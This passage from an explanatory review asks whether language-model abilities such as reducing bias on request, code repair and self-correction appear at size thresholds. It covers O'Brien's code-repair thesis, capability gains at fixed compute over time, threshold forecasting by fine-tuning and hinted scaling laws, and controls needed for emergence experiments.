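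This evidence is suggestive, but both comparisons have problems. Two continuations from neighbouring rounds may be almost equally toxic, which would make it hard to choose between them. A model that has just received several requests to avoid stereotypes may also hesitate to name a stereotyped group even if it could. "Innate" is also an odd word for something a model acquires in training. The useful finding is that a model can produce a better answer without being able to recognise it as better, much as Claude 3 Haiku corrected mathematics answers that it hadn't flagged as wrong.

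The Mistral study offers a possible reason. The request to avoid bias worked more often when the right answer already ranked high among the model's likely answers. On Winogender, the right answer's average rank was 1.79 when the request worked and 2.03 when it didn't. The difference is small compared with the variation between questions, but it is in the same direction on every test in that comparison. If a request only changes the model's choice between answers that are already close, any change in training that moves the right answer slightly up the ranking could make a smaller model pass.

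The threshold therefore most likely moved from 22 to 3.8 billion parameters because developers had become better at training small models to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues describe the same shift in instruction training itself. At first it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to much larger models.

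No experiment has changed only the instruction training, so this remains an inference. The 22-billion figure was never a minimum for all models. Liu and colleagues note in the Mistral study that researchers had already reduced bias with instructions in 2021, using versions of T5 and GPT-2 with more than a billion parameters but far fewer than 22 billion.

### Bug fixing without a jump

In a master's thesis, *Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien (2024) looked for a size threshold in code repair and found none. O'Brien tested four models from the CodeGen1-multi family, which is trained on code, with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. Each model had to correct 100 faulty Java methods in which generic names replaced the original ones. The faults had been made by people rather than by the models, and the models got no test results or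 error messages.

O'Brien scored the answers in three ways. Exact match requires the model's code to be identical to the reference answer. BLEU scores the two from 0 to 1 on how many short runs of words they share, and CodeBLEU adapts this to the structure of programs. Exact match was zero for every combination of size and prompt except one, in which the largest model got one method right. The table shows the BLEU scores.

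| Prompt | 350 million | 2.7 billion | 6.1 billion | 16.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that label the faulty and fixed versions | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| An instruction to fix the code | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| The instruction and a comment that introduces the fixed code | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The choice of prompt made far more difference than a 46-fold increase in size. O'Brien therefore treats emergence as a property of a model, task, measure and prompt together. This definition is sensible, and it limits the result to these models, prompts and task.

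However, neither kind of measure was well suited to finding a threshold. Exact match was so strict that every model scored about zero. BLEU was too lenient, because a faulty method is usually almost identical to the corrected one. In O'Brien's example, the correction only adds two items to a list of arguments, so a model that copied the faulty code unchanged would still get a high BLEU score.

The statistical test also misses large jumps. O'Brien fitted a straight line to the four scores and counted a result as potentially emergent only if the typical distance from the line exceeded 0.10. Suppose the three smaller models had scored 0% and the largest 60%. Because the largest model is so much bigger than the others, a straight line fits these scores fairly well. The typical distance is about 0.09, so the test would have classified the jump as ordinary growth.

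In a second experiment with altered variable names, the test did flag a drop with the plain instruction, where BLEU fell from 0.36 at 6.1 billion parameters to 0.01 at 16.1 billion. After reading the outputs, O'Brien attributed this to the program that extracted the answers, which kept only the first full line of each response. The one apparent sign of a threshold in repair therefore probably came from the format of the responses.

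The negative result is weak evidence that code repair lacks a threshold, but it shows that 16 billion parameters didn't guarantee the ability in an older model without feedback. Arimbur later found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters repaired 30% of its failed HumanEval programs, but that model was from a newer generation and could read error messages and try several times.

### The same computation in later years

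If better training moves thresholds, later models should do more with the same computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation exceed. This score shows roughly how well a model of that scale can do with good training after pretraining.

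The limit was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. It hardly moved on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). On these four, the share of newer models below the old limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. The clearest exception was the hardest level of the MATH problems, where the limit kept rising.

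A second analysis used parameter count instead of computation and estimated how well the best 13-billion-parameter models could do at the start and end of the whole period.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

A researcher who tested 13-billion-parameter models only at the start would have concluded that they were too small for hard mathematics. The exact values are estimates that depend on the shape of the fitted curve, but the change is very large.

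The size threshold may appear to fall partly because small models are now trained for longer, and not only because data and methods have improved. Comparing models with the same number of parameters doesn't account for differences in the amount of training. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by training computation, the upper limit of MATH scores rose mainly among models trained with the most computation, with little sign of progress among those trained with less.

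The models could also have scored higher in mathematics because they had already seen the test problems. A check on AIME 2025, a newer competition, found no clear evidence of this, but it can't rule it out for MATH, which is older than all the models in that comparison.

Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, so later training adds much more to mathematical reasoning than to knowledge. None of the six benchmarks measures self-repair, but if it follows the same pattern, its threshold should fall faster for errors that a model can find by recalculating than for facts that it never learned. In early results from PaLM 2, self-criticism improved with size on word problems but not on popular misconceptions, which suggests a similar division.

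### Predicting a threshold from models below it

A good explanation of a threshold should help predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a task they had performed at chance. Fine-tuning moved the threshold towards less capable models. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data and fitting a curve to the results, they could estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

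They checked the method on four benchmarks where larger open models had already shown the ability, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models with up to four times as much training computation would have it. Doubling both a model's parameters and its training data takes roughly four times the computation, so the method can make predictions only for somewhat larger models.

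van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead of training the model. They put part of a correct solution in the prompt, either its beginning or the whole text with some words masked. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. Stronger hints raised accuracy smoothly, even in models that scored almost zero without them.

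One test used Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K without hints, these models scored near zero until training computation reached about 10²² operations. When they could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, so the jump appeared with about a thousandth of the computation.

Leaving out the upper and lower limits on accuracy, their formula is

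accuracy = σ(a × log₁₀ computation + b × hint level + c)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the results. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, for example, raising the hint level by 0.5 has the same effect as ten times as much computation. Once the researchers know this exchange rate from small models, they can set the hint level to zero and predict how a large model will do without help.

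Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. With hints, their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same small models, without hints, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The best Delphi forecast used the version with a stronger model that received the solution, so it requires a suitable stronger model and known answers.

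Given these results, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks every part of an ability. But the results are about answering questions, and no one has yet forecast self-repair this way. An experimenter could try by giving a model increasingly specific hints, first that its solution contains an error, then which half contains it, then the exact step. If small models' repair rate rose smoothly as the hints became more specific, the same kind of formula might predict how large a model must be to repair its errors without hints.

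### Controls for a claim of emergence

A convincing test of whether self-repair emerges with size would need one family of models that share their data, architecture and later training. Three or four sizes are too few to tell a jump from a steady rise. Delphi covers twelve levels of computation. It has three separately trained models at every level except the highest, and comparing them shows how much results vary by chance. Researchers would have to give every size the same instruction training before testing self-repair, or they would repeat the problem with OLMo and Phi-3.

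The models should also begin with similar accuracy, which is hard to arrange. If all sizes answer the same questions, the larger models have fewer errors to repair, but if each size gets questions it answers correctly about half the time, the larger models face harder questions. Running both versions would show whether the threshold depends on this choice. In the second version, the researchers should select questions using different attempts from those the models will revise. Otherwise they will pick some questions that a model got wrong by bad luck, and a second attempt will tend to look like a repair.

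Matching compute means giving each model as many tokens for fresh attempts as for revision. Comparisons between model sizes should also account for compute, because the compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model can make almost nine attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. When a program can test the answers, nine attempts by the smaller model may do as well as one attempt and a repair by the larger model.

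Both answers must also be readable, because small models fail at the required format more often, and format recovery can create or hide a threshold. Restricting the model's last few tokens to valid answers solves most of this problem. For code and other long answers, someone has to read a sample of the failures, as O'Brien did.

Finally, the researchers need several prompts, including a neutral one that doesn't imply that the answer is wrong. They should choose the prompts on a separate set of questions and report the threshold for each, since a prompt that works well at one model size may work badly at another. In the experiment with Phi-3 and Llama 2, that would have meant reporting that a simple request succeeded from 3.8 billion parameters upwards, and that reasoning first helped consistently only at 70 billion.
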